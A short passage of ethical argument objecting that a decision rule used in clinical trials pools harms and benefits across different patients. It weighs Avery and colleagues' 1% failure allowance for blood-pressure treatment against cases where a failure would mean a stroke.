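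Another objection to using the rule with patients is that it adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same party. That is reasonable for a factory that breaks its own drill bits and later drills faster, but in a clinical trial one patient may bear all the harm while later patients get the benefit. Under Avery and colleagues' 1% allowance, a failure means a smaller fall in blood pressure than standard care would have given. The allowance would be much harder to defend if a failure meant a stroke.
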